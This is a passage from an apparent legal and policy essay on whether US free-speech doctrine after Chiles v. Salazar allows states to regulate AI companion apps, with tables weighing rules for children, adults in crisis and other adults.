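The most important later decision is *Chiles v. Salazar*. On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy was subject to strict scrutiny as applied to talk therapy by a licensed counsellor. Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado had argued that it was regulating professional conduct, but the majority found that the law targeted speech based on viewpoint (Haynes Boone, *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*, 2026). In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, interprets the ruling to mean that governments can't avoid the First Amendment by relabelling speech as conduct.

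*Chiles* makes it harder to hold companions to therapists' standards, because governments now have less power over what therapists say. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* notes that the majority claimed to limit its ruling to treatments that consist only of speech. That limit wouldn't help a regulator much, since companions also work almost entirely through words.

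The ruling could also threaten parts of New York's list of forbidden features. The state forbids a companion to encourage a child to keep secrets but lets it encourage the child to tell a parent, and a court might regard that as favouring one viewpoint. CCIA complained that the ban on encouraging self-isolation could even cover basic public health warnings, but its letter asking the governor to veto the bill didn't explicitly mention the First Amendment. The Business Council raised constitutional concerns about age checks. NetChoice has made a fuller constitutional argument against Connecticut's companion bill, calling it content-based and unconstitutionally vague. No court appears to have ruled on New York's law.

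Courts have reached different conclusions about laws restricting social media for minors. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's two-hour default for children's companions could face the same challenge. In June, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (Masnick, 2026) attributes the decision to moral panic. In August, a federal judge again refused to block California's law against showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge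 didn't consider algorithms that predict what users will find interesting to be protected speech.

The California ruling gives some support to rules on how companies train companions. One way to tell whether a rule regulates design or speech is to ask whether an inspector could apply it without reading a conversation. An inspector could do this for a ban on rewarding a model for longer chats, which regulates design, but not for a ban on saying "I'm proud of you," which regulates speech. The table applies this test to several possible rules. Each rule's legal prospects are estimates, because none of these decisions involved an AI companion.

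| Rule | Can an inspector apply it without reading chats? | Likely prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Don't train models to prolong conversations | Yes | Good |
| Turn off notifications to children by default | Yes | Fairly good |
| Limit children's daily use by default | Yes | Uncertain after the Virginia ruling |
| Don't make empty promises when users leave | No | Fairly good if courts treat them as commercial deception |
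| Don't praise children or express feelings to them | No | Poor for ordinary praise |

Calling a rule a design rule doesn't protect it from legal challenge. NetChoice is also challenging an Arkansas law against design features that could "cause" addiction or suicide (MediaPost, *NetChoice To Court*, 2026). Required notices raise a different problem because they make companies say something. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes a suit against warning messages that the state will require on social media. A notice that a companion is an AI should be easier to defend than a warning about its effects, because nobody disputes that the companion is an AI.

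Evidence matters most for rules that face strict scrutiny. When the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, it rejected studies that showed correlation without proving that the games caused harm. Much of the research linking companions to loneliness has the same weakness. A state could defend a ban on companions encouraging a child's suicide much more easily than a ban on friendliness, because it wouldn't need a study to show that the encouragement is dangerous.

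### Children, adults in crisis and other adults

The five premises are not equally strong for everyone:

| Premise | Children | Adults in crisis | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship can do harm | Plausible, with few trials | Plausible, and the harm can be fatal | True in some cases, at an unknown rate |
| Users can't detect or avoid it | Usually true | Often true while the crisis lasts | True of hidden tactics |
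| The market doesn't correct it | Usually true | Usually true | Partly true |
| The law can identify it | Tactics, yes; dependence, with difficulty | Open statements of danger, yes | Tactics, yes; dependence, rarely |
| Acting does more good than harm | Likely for narrow rules | Likely for crisis support | Likely for rules on honesty and leaving |

Children can't judge a company's motives or agree to its terms, and the case for protecting them depends more on this than on trials, most of which have studied adults. Paternalism is also a much weaker objection, since adults routinely make decisions for children. CCIA reasonably objects to treating teenagers like much younger children, but its proposal to protect only those under 13 goes too far. A gay teenager with hostile parents may badly need someone to confide in, and parental controls that revealed his conversations could put him in danger.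 Rules against manipulation can apply to every minor, but limits on a companion's memory or displays of affection should loosen with age.

An adult in crisis may be unable to make decisions they would normally make well. Doctors can sometimes treat people without their consent in an emergency, and the same reasoning supports requiring an AI companion to offer help, stop encouraging dangerous plans and never urge secrecy. The exception should end with the emergency. Someone who was suicidal and has recovered shouldn't still have a restricted companion months later, and people who expect lasting restrictions may hide how they feel.

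For other adults, governments have good reason to forbid deception, stop companies from obstructing people who want to leave, and require notice before a companion disappears, but not yet to limit how affectionate a companion is or how long someone can talk to it. Under these rules Graham could still spend four hours a night with his companion and lose touch with his sister, and the government would have to accept that, as it does when people withdraw into work or television.
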